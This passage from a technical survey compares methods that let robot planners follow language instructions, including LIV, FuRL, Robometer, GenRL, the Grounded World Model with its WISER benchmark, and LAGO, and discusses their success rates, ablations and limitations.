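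A planning test gave more direct evidence. Ma and colleagues planned with a learned video predictor on LOReL's simulated table, and with the simulator's true dynamics on five FrankaKitchen tasks. They compared LIV as trained on human video with versions fine-tuned on recordings from each environment. The figures are success rates.

| Score | Kitchen | Table |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's loss | 3.2% | 30.7% |
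| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's loss | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| LIV, human video only | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, fine-tuned | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| LOReL | 9.6% | 47.9% |

The second and third rows give the clearest evidence that frame order helps. Both methods start from the same model and use the same recordings, but CLIP's loss uses only the last frame of each video, while LIV's also uses the earlier ones. Using the earlier frames added 12 points in the kitchen and nearly 15 at the table.

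LIV's lead over LOReL is less secure. With three rounds of CEM at the table instead of one, LIV reached 57.8% and LOReL 55.4%. In the kitchen, LOReL reached 16.8% when it was trained from a pretrained image encoder. A longer search or a better encoder therefore seems to provide much of the value objective's gain over a simple completion classifier.

The 20% success rate in the kitchen is also low, given that the simulator supplied perfect predictions and the search began with a fixed motion that brought the robot's hand near the right object. Since there was no world model, the failures must have come from the score or the search.

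### Correcting the score during learning

In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked more closely at how such scores go wrong. They plotted the cosine similarity between image and instruction while an expert controller performed the simulated task "press a button from the top". The similarity reflected some parts of the task but did not rise steadily as the gripper neared its goal.

They then trained agents with this kind of score. On a task that required closing a window, the agent moved its gripper close to the window without touching the handle. On a door-opening task, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door and stayed there, again without touching the handle. The agent had matched the arm's position in a successful attempt without moving the door. A planner could make the same mistake if its objective rewarded the arm's final position.

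The remedy in FuRL (Fuzzy VLM rewards-aided RL) leaves the vision-language model frozen and adds a small trainable network to each of its two outputs, one for images and one for text. The training loss compares pairs of images. If a should score higher than b, the loss is

max(0, score(b) − score(a) + δ)

so it is zero only when a leads by at least the margin δ. In one kind of pair, a comes from a successful episode and b from a failed one. In the other, both come from the same successful episode and a is the later frame. With δ = 0.1, a later frame that scores 0.30 against 0.25 for an earlier one still produces a loss of 0.05.

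This correction needs successful episodes, which an agent misled by its score may never produce. FuRL therefore switches control during each episode between this agent and a second one that learns only from the true success signal. The second agent can move the robot out of a position where the first would stay stuck. Before any episode succeeds, FuRL can also rank failed states by their distance from a goal image.

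Fu and colleagues report that FuRL outperformed standard reinforcement-learning agents in Meta-World, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, when the agents were rewarded only for success. But FuRL needs an existing way to detect success, and it corrects the score through repeated attempts at the task. A planner that has just received a new sentence has no success detector and has not yet attempted the task, so FuRL gives evidence that the score needs correcting but does not show how such a planner could correct it.

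### When a later frame is further from the goal

All these methods assume that a later frame is closer to the goal. This assumption fails when a robot drops a marker on the way to a pen holder, because the robot then has more work left than it had a second before. If the recording is labeled "put the marker in the pen holder", training by frame order still gives the frames after the drop a high score.

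LOReL mostly avoids this problem because its annotators describe what happened, so "drop the marker" is an accurate label for that episode. The problem arises when the label states what the robot was supposed to do. Even successful recordings contain detours, such as lifting the hat too high, and measuring progress by frame order counts every detour as progress. Repetitive tasks cause a different problem. In a video of someone stirring a pot, nearly the same image appears every second, and a score based on a single image cannot assign it both early and late progress.

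Frame order can also teach a model to reward the wrong thing. Ma and colleagues tested this with R3M, an image encoder whose training includes a language-based progress score that should be higher for frames further apart in time. In the kitchen planning test, R3M succeeded in 8.8% of trials without fine-tuning, compared with 1.3% for LIV. When the researchers replaced the instructions with random ones, R3M's success on the original tasks rose to 12.1%. Its score evidently favoured any large visible change, and because the hand started next to the right object, a large change was often the correct one. The same replacement reduced the fine-tuned LIV's success from 20.0% to zero, as expected if its score depends on the instruction.

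Newer systems still use frame order. For example, *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* explains that LAGO learns its target states from demonstrations in which a frame's position stands for its degree of completion. This assumption poses a particular problem for a planner that scores candidate futures directly, because most of the futures it samples are failures, which a score trained only on successes was never trained to rank.

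### Learning from failed attempts

*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by comparing whole attempts. It is hard to say whether a robot that dropped the marker completed 40% or 60% of its task, but easy to say that a successful attempt was better.

Their dataset, RBM-1M, contains more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people and simulated episodes. It deliberately includes many failures. The model, Robometer, builds on a generative vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, but it reads its scores from added output layers instead of generated words. It takes the instruction and up to eight frames of video, so it can use what happened earlier in the attempt. Training adds three losses:

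- The progress loss applies to expert demonstrations. Frame t of a recording with T frames has the target t/T, which is the old frame-order label.
- The preference loss applies to pairs of recordings. The model must predict which one better carries out the instruction.
- The success loss trains a yes-or-no output that should switch to yes at the end of a successful recording.

Nobody had to judge the pairs by hand. Some pairs contain a success and a failure at the same task. Others contain a recording of the instructed task and a recording of a different task, whose progress target is zero throughout. A third kind uses a successful recording with part of it played backward, where the progress targets fall, to imitate a robot undoing its own work.

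Liang and colleagues evaluated the model on 976 new recordings from three institutions and six kinds of robot or hand. They measured the correlation between the score and time in successful recordings. They also used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts at the same task, where 1 means a perfect order and −1 a reversed one.

| Training | Correlation with time | Ranking of attempts (τ) |
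|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| The same, with failed attempts added | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation with time hardly changes, while the quality of the ranking of attempts doubles. A score can therefore rise almost perfectly with time on successful videos and still be poor at telling success from failure. This weakens a popular kind of evidence, since VIP and LIV also used rising curves on successful videos to support their scores. The ranking of attempts is much more relevant for a planner.

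Robometer's strongest competitor was RoboReward, a vision-language model that grades progress from 1 to 5. Its two versions reached a τ of 0.50 and 0.47. When a robot dropped a marker just short of the pen holder, Robometer's progress estimate fell sharply, while RoboReward's stayed high. Over one training run on a real robot, RoboReward gave 6 correct success signals and 45 false ones, while Robometer gave 18 correct signals and no false ones. The robot's success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward.

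The team also tested Robometer inside a planner on a small scale. DreamZero, a world model that generates short videos together with the robot actions that should produce them, proposed six futures of 1.6 seconds each. Robometer scored them, and the robot carried out the actions from the highest-scoring one. The task was to put an ice cream on a pink plate in a scene crowded with other plates. DreamZero alone succeeded in 20% of trials, usually failing because it chose the wrong plate. Using Robometer to choose among the six futures raised the success rate to 70%.

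This is promising evidence that a learned progress score can help choose between predicted futures. But it comes from ten trials of one task, and the main difficulty was identifying the right plate, which may depend little on judging progress. DreamZero also receives the instruction, so all six candidates were already attempts at the task. A CEM search would be a much harder test of the score, because CEM would use it to rank thousands of futures, most of them useless, and would repeatedly sample around the highest-scoring ones.

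Speed would be another obstacle. Each decision took about 28 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating video. Robometer's scoring took 0.6 to 1 second. At that rate, scoring the 8,000 futures V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates for a single action would take at least 13 minutes, unless larger batches made it faster.

### The price of a learned score

An off-the-shelf CLIP reward requires one sentence per task. The learned scores also require recordings, usually from the robot's own surroundings. LIV's kitchen results depended on 250 demonstrations of the five test tasks. Without them, LIV scored 1.3% despite training on 90,000 clips of people in real kitchens.

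If such demonstrations exist, a robot could also learn to imitate them directly. Ma and colleagues trained imitation policies with the fine-tuned LIV model as the encoder. Imitation succeeded in 32.3% of kitchen trials, and planning with the LIV score succeeded in 20.0%. In the table trials, where the recordings showed random motion, imitation succeeded in 35.8% and planning in 55.2%. The two kinds of test differ in other respects, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Nair and colleagues' finding that LOReL beat imitation by more than 25% on random data. A learned score seems most useful when a laboratory has many recordings but few that show the task done well.

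Robometer shifts much of this effort to a single large training run, and its results on unfamiliar robots are the best evidence so far that many laboratories could use the same score. Fine-tuning on local data still helped a great deal, raising Robometer's τ from 0.44 to 0.80 on RoboFAC, a collection of about 11,000 robot attempts, most of which failed.

All the scores in this family also take images as input. LOReL and Robometer worked with models that predict video, and LIV worked with either predicted video or a simulator. To work with a latent world model, these scores would need a decoder or a translator, as an off-the-shelf CLIP score does.

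## Planning inside a video-language embedding space

To use a language score without decoding its predictions into images, a latent planner needs either a network trained to translate between the world model's space and the embedding model's space, or a world model trained in the embedding space from the start. With the second approach, the planner can compare its predictions with a sentence directly.

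The argument for the second approach is strong because the embedding model has already learned what words refer to, from far more video and text than a robot laboratory could collect. The world model only has to learn how the features change when the robot moves, which it can do from recordings without captions, rewards or success labels. The embedding model stays frozen, so training on a small robot dataset cannot erase what it has learned.

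### GenRL: translating between two spaces

*GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024) takes the translation approach. Its world model resembles DreamerV3, with a recurrent predictor and, unlike a JEPA, a decoder that reconstructs the image from the latent state. The language knowledge comes from InternVideo2, a frozen video-language model that embeds either eight video frames or a text as a vector of 768 numbers.

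A network called the connector takes an InternVideo2 vector and outputs the sequence of latent states that a matching clip would produce in the world model. Training it requires no captions, because running any recorded clip through both encoders gives a matching pair.

The connector is trained only on video vectors, but at test time it receives a text vector. Contrastive training doesn't require matching text and video vectors to coincide, and in practice the two kinds occupy different regions of the space, a separation called the modality gap. GenRL therefore has a second network, the aligner, that moves a text vector toward the video vectors before passing it to the connector. The robot data contain no text to train the aligner on, so Mazzaglia and colleagues added random noise to video vectors and trained the aligner to recover the originals. They hoped it would then handle a text vector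 like another noisy video vector. On a scale where 0 is a random agent and 1 an expert, GenRL averaged 0.76 with the aligner and 0.17 without it.

GenRL trains a policy for each sentence instead of searching over actions. The training uses reinforcement learning inside the world model, without acting in the real environment. The connector turns the sentence into a sequence of target states, and the reward at each imagined step is the cosine similarity between the imagined state and the target state, after both pass through the first layer of the decoder. The imagined and target sequences may start at different points. For example, a robot told to run may be lying on the ground, while the target sequence begins mid-stride. GenRL therefore slides the target sequence along the imagined one and starts comparing them where they match best.

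The researchers tested 35 tasks in five simulated environments, four with walking or running bodies and one with a robot arm in a kitchen. The table gives average scores on the 14 tasks that the researchers deliberately included in the training recordings.

| Source of the reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Image-language model, best of four methods | 0.33 |
| Video-language model without a world model, best of three methods | 0.41 |
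| Video-language model, world-model states translated into embeddings | 0.70 |
| GenRL, sentence translated into world-model states | 0.80 |

WM-CLIP, the method in the third row, does the translation that a latent planner would need to use a CLIP score. It uses the same world model as GenRL but translates in the opposite direction: it predicts an embedding from each imagined state and compares that with the text. GenRL, which translates the sentence instead, scored 0.10 higher. The choice of embedding model mattered much more. WM-CLIP scored only 0.30 with an image-language model, and when a two-legged body was told to run, switching to a video-language model raised its score from 0.05 to 0.70. A single frame shows only a pose, and many poses from a run also occur when a body is falling or standing still.

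WM-CLIP also did poorly with LIV's embeddings. In the kitchen environment, it averaged 0.17 with the public version of LIV, which had not been fine-tuned on that environment, while GenRL averaged 0.76. This agrees with Ma and colleagues' own finding that LIV needs recordings from the environment where it is used.

GenRL has practical limits as a way to instruct a robot. Training a policy for one sentence took up to five hours on one graphics card, although learning usually levelled off after about a fifth of the training steps. The researchers also had to tune the wording of prompts. They used "spider running fast" for the four-legged robot, and "praying" to make a body sit on its knees. The decoder helped with this because it can draw the target states the model derives from a prompt, so researchers can check the interpretation before training a policy.

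The decoder is also a weakness, since the world model has to learn to reconstruct images. In Minecraft the reconstructions were blurry, and the team expected the targets to be too vague for an instruction such as attacking a zombie. The training data also limits the method. When told to open a kitchen cabinet that probably never opened in the training data, the arm reached for it but did not open it.

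### The Grounded World Model: predicting before the readout

Li and colleagues remove both the translation and the decoder. Their Grounded World Model (GWM) makes predictions in the embedding space of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, a retrieval model from Alibaba's Qwen team that maps images, videos and text into the same space. According to *Qwen3-VL-Embedding and Qwen3-VL-Reranker* (2026), the larger of the embedding model's two versions has 8 billion parameters and returns a vector of 4,096 numbers.

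In that model, a vision encoder first turns a clip into tokens, which are feature vectors that retain information about where things are and when. A large transformer, which acts as the readout, then compresses the tokens and any text into one vector. GWM freezes both parts and inserts a trainable predictor between them. It can therefore predict detailed features, as DINO-WM does, and still produce a vector that a planner can compare with a sentence.

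One planning step runs as follows.

1. A separate module proposes candidate motions, each a sequence of future joint positions.
2. A renderer draws the robot in a few poses along each motion, as the real camera would see it. The robot appears alone on a black background.
3. The frozen vision encoder turns the current camera image and these drawings into tokens.
4. The predictor turns these tokens into the tokens of the future camera frames.
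5. The frozen readout compresses the predicted tokens into one vector.
6. The same readout turns the instruction and the current camera image into a goal vector.
7. The planner executes the candidate whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the goal vector.

The drawings in step 2 replace the list of numbers that most world models take as the action, because a vision encoder can process a picture of an arm reaching to the left but not seven joint angles. Rendering the drawings needs only a geometric model of the robot and the camera's calibration.

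The predictor learns by minimising the squared difference between its output and the encoding of what the camera really recorded next:

L(θ) = ‖P_θ(E(o, R(a))) − E(o⁺)‖²

Here o is the current camera image, a is the motion, R is the renderer and E is the frozen vision encoder. P_θ is the predictor, and its weights θ are the only thing that training changes. The symbol o⁺ stands for the recorded future frames. At planning time, the cost of a motion is

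C(a) = −(z · z_g) / (‖z‖ ‖z_g‖), with z = B(P_θ(E(o, R(a)))) and z_g = B(ℓ, E(o))

where B is the frozen readout, ℓ is the instruction, z is the vector of the predicted future and z_g is the goal vector. The fraction is the cosine similarity. A fixed prompt accompanies ℓ and asks the model to retrieve the video that would best complete the task.

The instruction ℓ appears only in the second equation, so GWM is trained without captions. The goal vector, like the prediction, depends on the current image, presumably because a phrase such as "the leftmost cube" has no definite meaning without the scene.

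The encoder turns a six-frame clip into 1,620 tokens of 4,096 numbers each. The predictor has 747 million parameters and outputs all the tokens of the future clip in a single pass. V-JEPA 2-AC, in contrast, feeds its own output back in at every step, so its errors can build up over a rollout.

### WISER: old motions, new words and pictures

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) increasingly control robots by mapping camera images and an instruction directly to actions. Developers usually build a VLA by fine-tuning a pretrained vision-language model on robot demonstrations, hoping the robot will inherit the model's general knowledge. Li and colleagues designed a benchmark called WISER (World-knowledge Integrated Semantic Embodied Reasoning) to test whether it does.

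Each simulated scene has four coloured cubes and three pictures on a table. The robot must put a particular cube on a particular picture, which makes 12 tasks per scene. There are 24 categories of picture, including flags, animals, company logos and musical instruments. Each category has one training scene and one test scene, for a total of 288 training tasks and 288 test tasks. The test scenes contain new pictures, new cube colours and new wording. For example, a training task may ask for the logo of Ferrari, and a test task for "the fast food chain known for the golden arches". Every scene requires the same 12 motions, so if a robot fails a test task, it should be because it didn't understand the task.

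Li and colleagues trained GWM on six demonstrations of each training task, without the instructions. They also fine-tuned ten VLAs on the same demonstrations, with the instructions. During a test, GWM's planner retrieves 12 candidates from the demonstrations by finding the moments when the robot's joints were closest to their current positions. GWM predicts three seconds ahead for each candidate, and the planner chooses again every second.

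| System | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GWM | 92% | 87% |
| InstructVLA, the best VLA on the test tasks | 89% | 47% |
| Wall-OSS, the second best | 100% | 40% |
| Average of ten VLAs | 90% | 22% |
| Random choice among 12 motions | 8% | 8% |

Two of the VLAs, SmolVLA and π0, completed at least 99% of the training tasks but only 8% of the test tasks, the rate expected from random choice. The usual failure was grasping the wrong cube or putting it on the wrong picture.

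GWM only has to select from finished motions, while a VLA has to generate its own. That advantage cannot explain most of the gap, because the VLAs reliably reproduced the same motions in the training scenes and failed in the test scenes by choosing the wrong object.

The more likely explanation is that fine-tuning let the VLAs perform the training tasks without using the meaning of the instructions. With 12 motions and a fixed set of training scenes, a network can memorise which motion goes with which scene and sentence, without recognising anything in the pictures. To check whether the pictures were too hard, Li and colleagues gave them to the vision-language model that InstructVLA was built from. Before fine-tuning on robot data, it identified the right picture in 81% of the test tasks. After fine-tuning, the robot's gripper reached the right picture in 51%. The researchers caution that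 naming a picture and reaching it are different tests, so the 30-point gap is not a precise measure of forgetting.

WISER therefore gives good evidence for keeping the pretrained model frozen, but much weaker evidence for scoring by embedding similarity. A system in which a frozen generative model names the right cube and picture, and a lookup then finds the matching motion, might also do well, but the benchmark comparison does not include one. The 87% success rate also depends on a program that splits each instruction into a picking part and a placing part. Without that program, GWM succeeded in 73% of the test tasks.

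### Removing one part at a time

Li and colleagues changed individual parts of the system while keeping the same kind of candidates and the same cosine score.

| Variant | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 92% | 87% |
| Predicts the final vector instead of tokens | 92% | 61% |
| Reads actions as numbers instead of drawings | 74% | 24% |
| Predicts pixels with a video model | 15% | 17% |
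| No prediction | 8% | 9% |
| Real futures instead of predicted ones | 90% | 93% |

Without the predictor, the readout receives the encoded camera image and the drawings of the robot as they are. With this input, the embedding model did no better than random choice at working out which picture the arm was heading for. The drawings contain the arm's whole path, but they show only the robot. Nothing in the input shows the cube in its new place, so the predictor has to supply that information.

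For the pixel variant, the researchers trained a video model called DreamDojo on the same demonstrations, generated a video for each candidate and encoded the video with the same embedding model. The videos looked plausible but often showed the wrong action. For example, a video might show the arm grasping the leftmost cube when the commands were for the cube next to it. The 17% therefore reflects how well one video model followed its commands. A model that followed them more accurately could score much higher, although generating a video for every candidate would still be slow.

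The variant that reads joint positions as numbers has to learn from the demonstrations what those numbers mean. Its success rate dropped from 74% to 24% between training and test tasks, much as the VLAs' did. Drawings probably generalise better because the same frozen encoder processes both the action and the scene. They also make it possible to change the robot. When Li and colleagues replaced the Franka arm with an xArm6, which has different joints and a different appearance, they supplied the new arm's 12 motions and geometric model but left GWM unchanged, and it completed 83% of the test tasks.

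The planner compares only the final vector with the instruction, so a simpler model could predict just that vector. This simplification made no difference on the training tasks but lowered the success rate on the test tasks by 26 points, mostly because the robot took the cube to the wrong place. DINO-WM had a similar drop on PushT when it used a single summary vector, so detailed features have given better plans in two quite different systems. Li and colleagues note that their comparison does not establish why the final vector generalises less well.

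The last row is a true-future test, which scores the real outcome of each motion instead of the world model's prediction. This separates scoring errors from prediction errors. With real futures the planner completed 93% of the test tasks, so GWM's imperfect predictions lowered its success rate by about 6 points. On the training tasks it did slightly better with predicted futures than with real ones, but only by about six tasks out of 288. These results are reassuring because the readout was trained only on encodings of real video and could easily have been inaccurate on the predictor's approximations.

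The true-future result fell to 33% with the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL-Embedding, so the approach depends on a strong embedding model. It needed relatively little robot data. GWM still completed 72% of the test tasks after training on 144 demonstrations from half of the categories, instead of the full 1,728.

### A simulated tabletop

WISER's motions are too limited to show that GWM works outside its own benchmark. For a broader test, the researchers trained a new version, again without captions, on about 75,000 real robot manipulation episodes from the DROID dataset and about 35,000 simulated pick-and-place episodes.

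They also replaced the source of the candidates. A depth camera measures the scene, and a program groups the measured points into objects without naming them. A separate network then proposes grasps, and a motion planner turns each grasp into a collision-free path. The system keeps 16 candidates spread across all the objects. GWM scores them and selects the object whose candidates have the highest average score. The grasping network then chooses the grasp for that object.

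In the test scene, a Franka arm had to pick up a banana, a puzzle cube or a bowl, or put a block into a red or a green bin. Li and colleagues ran five trials of each of 14 instructions, such as "pick up the fruit" or a request for the box with the colour of a tomato. They compared GWM with three other systems. The first, TiPToP, is a modular planner in which a generative vision-language model locates the objects and a symbolic planner works out the motion. It uses the same grasping network and motion-planning software as the GWM system. The second, π0.5, is Physical Intelligence's VLA, which the researchers did not fine-tune for the simulator. The third, V-JEPA 2-AC, received a goal image for each task and scored the same candidates as GWM.

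| System | Successes |
|---|---|
| GWM | 70/70 |
| TiPToP | 66/70 |
| π0.5, relaxed criterion | 37/70 |
| π0.5, strict criterion | 7/70 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 25/70 |

The perfect score is closer to 14 independent correct choices than to 70, because all the trials used one scene with one layout and the selection hardly varied between repetitions of an instruction. This is still far better than chance. Guessing among three objects for the ten picking instructions and two bins for the other four would get all 14 right about once in a million attempts. However, Li and colleagues chose the scoring camera after seeing results from two, and GWM scored 65/70 with the other one. They read the result as evidence of reliable understanding in this scene and warn against treating the margins as percentages that would carry over elsewhere.

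The strict criterion requires the object to be at least 15 centimetres above its starting height when the trial ends. By that standard π0.5 never succeeded at picking, although it often reached for the right object, lifted it and dropped it. The relaxed criterion counts any lift of more than a centimetre. Some of the placing failures were also drops, so even the relaxed figure does not measure only how well π0.5 understood the instructions.

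V-JEPA 2-AC succeeded in every trial where the target was the bowl or the green bin, and in none of the others. A system that ignored the goal image and always chose the bowl and the green bin would get the same 25 successes. Assran and colleagues built V-JEPA 2-AC to search for short movements toward a series of sub-goal images, but here it had to judge complete trajectories against a single final image. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about whether a sentence is a better goal than an image, but it does suggest that GWM's way of scoring long motions is better suited to this setup.

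TiPToP is the most informative comparison because it also keeps its vision-language model separate from the robot's motor skills. It failed only once on each of four instructions. So on this scene, embedding similarity had an advantage of at most a few scattered trials over a generative model that locates the named object.

### A real arm

The tests on a real Franka arm gave the same impression. Li and colleagues used two scenes and tested six picking and six placing instructions, with five trials each. The objects included a drink, a croissant and a shoe-cleaning tool, and a human operator judged the outcomes. GWM succeeded in 55 of 60 trials and TiPToP in 52. Both counts exclude rounds in which a faulty sensor or driver prevented the system from planning.

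Five of TiPToP's eight failures came from one instruction, to put an object into a yellow box. TiPToP represents an open box as a solid block, which probably explains why it could not find a valid way to put anything inside. The GWM system measures the inside of the container, so it could find one. This difference is unrelated to language. Excluding that instruction, GWM succeeded in 51 of 55 trials and TiPToP in 52.

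GWM has a clearer advantage in speed and in not needing a remote model. It scored 16 candidates in parallel in 2.5 seconds, while TiPToP's call to a remote vision-language model typically took 6 seconds. The whole GWM system ran on one consumer graphics card. To use a gripper that differed from the one in most of GWM's training videos, the researchers only had to give the renderer the new gripper's shape.

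### Choosing among supplied motions

In all these comparisons, the candidate motions came from outside GWM. On WISER they came from demonstrations of the required movements, and on the tabletop they came from a grasping network and a motion planner that could already pick things up. The language score was needed to identify which object the sentence meant, but not to find a grasp or distinguish a firm grasp from one that would slip.

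Li and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that a search such as CEM is inefficient when only a few motions in a large space are useful. That is reasonable for picking and placing, where good grasping software exists. With this arrangement, though, most of the evidence for GWM comes from choosing among a short list of actions, while the planners in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC had to find their own. The researchers also ran two small CEM searches with GWM's score. One reliably found how to point at a named picture, but the other pushed a named cube correctly in only about half of the trials.

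A larger search would also be slow. GWM can process 16 candidates in parallel in 2.5 seconds. At that rate, scoring the 8,000 futures that V-JEPA 2-AC evaluates for one action would take about 20 minutes. A planner using GWM would need fewer decisions, because each candidate covers a longer motion than a single V-JEPA 2-AC action, but the readout alone is a transformer with billions of parameters that has to run once for every future.

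## Turning the instruction into a target state in the world model's own space

GWM needs a large model to compare every candidate future with the instruction. A planner can instead translate the instruction once, before the search, into a latent state like those the world model's encoder produces. The search then minimises the ordinary goal-image cost, ‖ẑ − g‖², with the translated instruction as g. Mazzaglia and colleagues' GenRL made a similar translation, but through a video-language model's embedding space. More recent systems learn the translation directly from scenes paired with sentences.

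The main argument for this approach is about reliability more than speed. According to *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, similarity between text and images is noisy and hard to optimise. Fu and colleagues' agents, for example, moved a gripper close to a window without ever touching the handle. A CEM search makes the noise more harmful because it samples around the highest-scoring futures. Latent distance has flaws too, but it has already guided successful searches in DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. If language only sets the target, a translation error can still send the robot to the wrong place, but the rest of the planner works as it does with a goal image.

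### LAGO: one predictor with two modes

LAGO builds on DINO-WM's design but gives the predictor two modes, both of which take the current patch vectors as input. In the first, the predictor also receives an action and outputs the next latent state, as in DINO-WM. In the second, it receives an instruction, encoded by the frozen text model EmbeddingGemma, and a completion scalar ρ between 0 and 1. It then outputs the latent state in which the task should be a fraction ρ complete.

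The training examples for the second mode come from demonstrations with captions. Take a demonstration of G frames, numbered from 0 to G − 1. The training program picks a frame j as the current state and a later frame k as the target, and sets

ρ = (k − j) / (G − 1 − j)

In a demonstration of 21 frames, with j = 4 and k = 12, this gives ρ = 8/16 = 0.5, because frame 12 is halfway between frame 4 and the last frame. The last frame always has ρ = 1.

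Both modes use the same regression loss, ‖z̃ − z‖², where z̃ is the predictor's output and z is the encoding of the actual later frame, either the next frame or frame k. The researchers could therefore mix both kinds of example in every batch and train one network of 15 million parameters. Only the first mode uses actions, so the captioned demonstrations need no record of the robot's actions.

LAGO uses frame order as a measure of progress, so a detour in a demonstration can still become a target. But it doesn't have to judge the progress of failed futures, because a future in which the robot drops the cup ends up far from the target.

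### The soft-minimum cost

Each time it plans or replans, LAGO predicts five targets, or subgoals, at ρ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. It predicts each one directly from the current state, so an error in one does not carry over to the next. The planner then searches over sequences of 10 actions.

The planner needs a single cost for a rollout with ten states and five subgoals. Adding up all the distances would be a poor choice. A rollout that passes through every subgoal in turn is far from most of them at any given moment, and the sum would penalise it for that. LAGO mainly counts the closest approach to each subgoal. If dₕ is the mean squared difference between the rollout's state at step h and a subgoal, the cost for that subgoal is

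−τ log Σₕ exp(−dₕ/τ)

This is a soft minimum, and the temperature τ controls how much steps other than the closest one count. The total cost is the sum of the soft minima for all the subgoals, optionally with less weight on later ones.

Suppose a three-step rollout has errors of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for one subgoal, and τ = 0.1. The exponentials are e⁻⁵ = 0.007, e⁻¹ = 0.368 and e⁻⁴ = 0.018, which add up to 0.393. The logarithm of this sum is −0.934, so the cost is about 0.093, just below the smallest error of 0.1 because the other two steps contribute a little. The table compares this rollout with one that stays at a constant distance from the subgoal.

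| Errors | Cost at τ = 0.001 | Cost at τ = 0.1 | Cost at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.093 | −0.780 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.299 | 0.190 | −0.799 |

At the two lower temperatures, the planner prefers the first rollout, which almost reaches the subgoal. At τ = 1 it prefers the second, which has a lower average error but never comes close. (The negative values are harmless because only the ranking matters.)

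The temperature τ strongly affected LAGO's success rate in Kingdom, a grid world that the researchers built for the paper. On 10-step routes, LAGO succeeded in 80% of trials at τ = 0.01, 10% at τ = 0.1 and none at τ = 0.3. Routes in Kingdom often curve around obstacles, and a high temperature pulls every step toward every subgoal, which favours a straight line. The researchers used τ = 0.001, which gave 70% in this test, within the margin of error of the best setting.

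### Results on long routes and a cube

In Kingdom, a knight has to carry out one of 30 instructions, such as "reach the left of the dragon". The walls, water and characters are in different places each episode, and stepping into water ends the episode. In a second environment, OGBench Cube, a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to given coordinates. Pixel-based planners have trouble predicting grasps, so all the planners use a rule that closes the gripper automatically near the cube.

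The experiments compared LAGO with four planners that received a goal image, including DINO-WM and the hierarchical planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*. They also included a behaviour-cloning policy, trained to imitate the demonstrated actions from the current state and the instruction. The table gives success rates. In its last column, LAGO's predictor plans toward oracle subgoals, which come from the true shortest path. Difficulty in Kingdom is the length of the route in steps. For the cube, it is the distance from gripper to cube plus the distance from cube to goal.

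| Task | Best image-goal planner | Cloning | LAGO | LAGO, oracle subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom, 2 | 98% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 6 | 78% | 56% | 97% | 100% |
| Kingdom, 10 | 15% | 30% | 84% | 98% |
| Kingdom, 14 | 0% | 10% | 39% | 76% |
| Kingdom, 18 | 0% | 1% | 8% | 39% |
| Cube, 0.08 | 86% | 70% | 85% | 94% |
| Cube, 0.12 | 43% | 35% | 60% | 74% |
| Cube, 0.2 | 9% | 45% | 55% | 46% |
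| Cube, 0.3 | 6% | 45% | 29% | 32% |
| Cube, 0.4 | 0% | 40% | 11% | 20% |

In a third environment, TwoRoom, an agent must pass through a narrow doorway into another room. LAGO and cloning both succeeded every time, while no image-goal planner succeeded at the greatest distance.

LAGO's lead over the image-goal planners is large, but most of it probably comes from the subgoals and not from language. The image-goal planners had to plan toward a distant goal image while looking only 10 steps ahead. Giving DINO-WM oracle subgoals raised its success rate on Kingdom's 10-step routes from 10% to 88%. When LAGO predicted only the final target, it failed completely in both Kingdom and TwoRoom. *SAGE* (Cheng, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gain without any language. Its planner predicts latent subgoals from a goal image and also uses them to propose actions. On PushT goals 150 steps away,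 this raised success from 4.7% to 64.7%.

The lead over cloning in Kingdom is more impressive, because the cloning policy learned from the same demonstrations and was also trained on their actions. On the cube, cloning did better at the two greatest distances, 0.3 and 0.4. Its figures there have a margin of error of about 11 points, so the difference at 0.3 could be chance, but the one at 0.4 is hard to attribute to chance. Oracle subgoals barely help at these distances, so the problem must lie mainly in predicting or finding the motion. The researchers suspect that grasping is hard for the action-conditioned predictor to model. In Kingdom, the subgoals are the weak point on long routes, where replacing them with oracle subgoals raised success from 39% to 76%.

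Training both modes together also seems to have improved the ordinary next-state predictions. Given the same oracle subgoals on Kingdom's 14-step routes, LAGO's predictor succeeded in 76% of trials and DINO-WM's in 46%.

These environments require only modest language understanding. The instructions in TwoRoom and on the cube are fixed templates with coordinates filled in, so they mainly test whether the model can read numbers. Kingdom's instructions refer to objects and their relations, and LAGO also outperformed vision-language rewards there, but training and testing use the same 30 goals.

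### Understanding new wording

An appendix to *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* tests LAGO on reworded instructions. The researchers trained LAGO on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated household tasks, and had a language model reword 18 of the task instructions. For example, "Put the moka pot on the stove" became "lift the espresso pot and rest it on the burner". LAGO predicted the final latent state for each of 289 rewordings. A prediction counted as correct if it was closer to the task's true final state than to any other candidate, drawn from the halfway and final states of tasks in the same scene. Guessing would be right about 12% of the time.

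The researchers then added 310,000 captioned clips from four other robot datasets, without their actions, and called the resulting model LAGO++.

| Model | All rewordings | Most distant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| LAGO, 15 million parameters | 79.2% | 56.9% |
| LAGO++, 15 million parameters | 89.7% | 76.1% |
| LAGO++, 59 million parameters | 94.6% | 87.4% |

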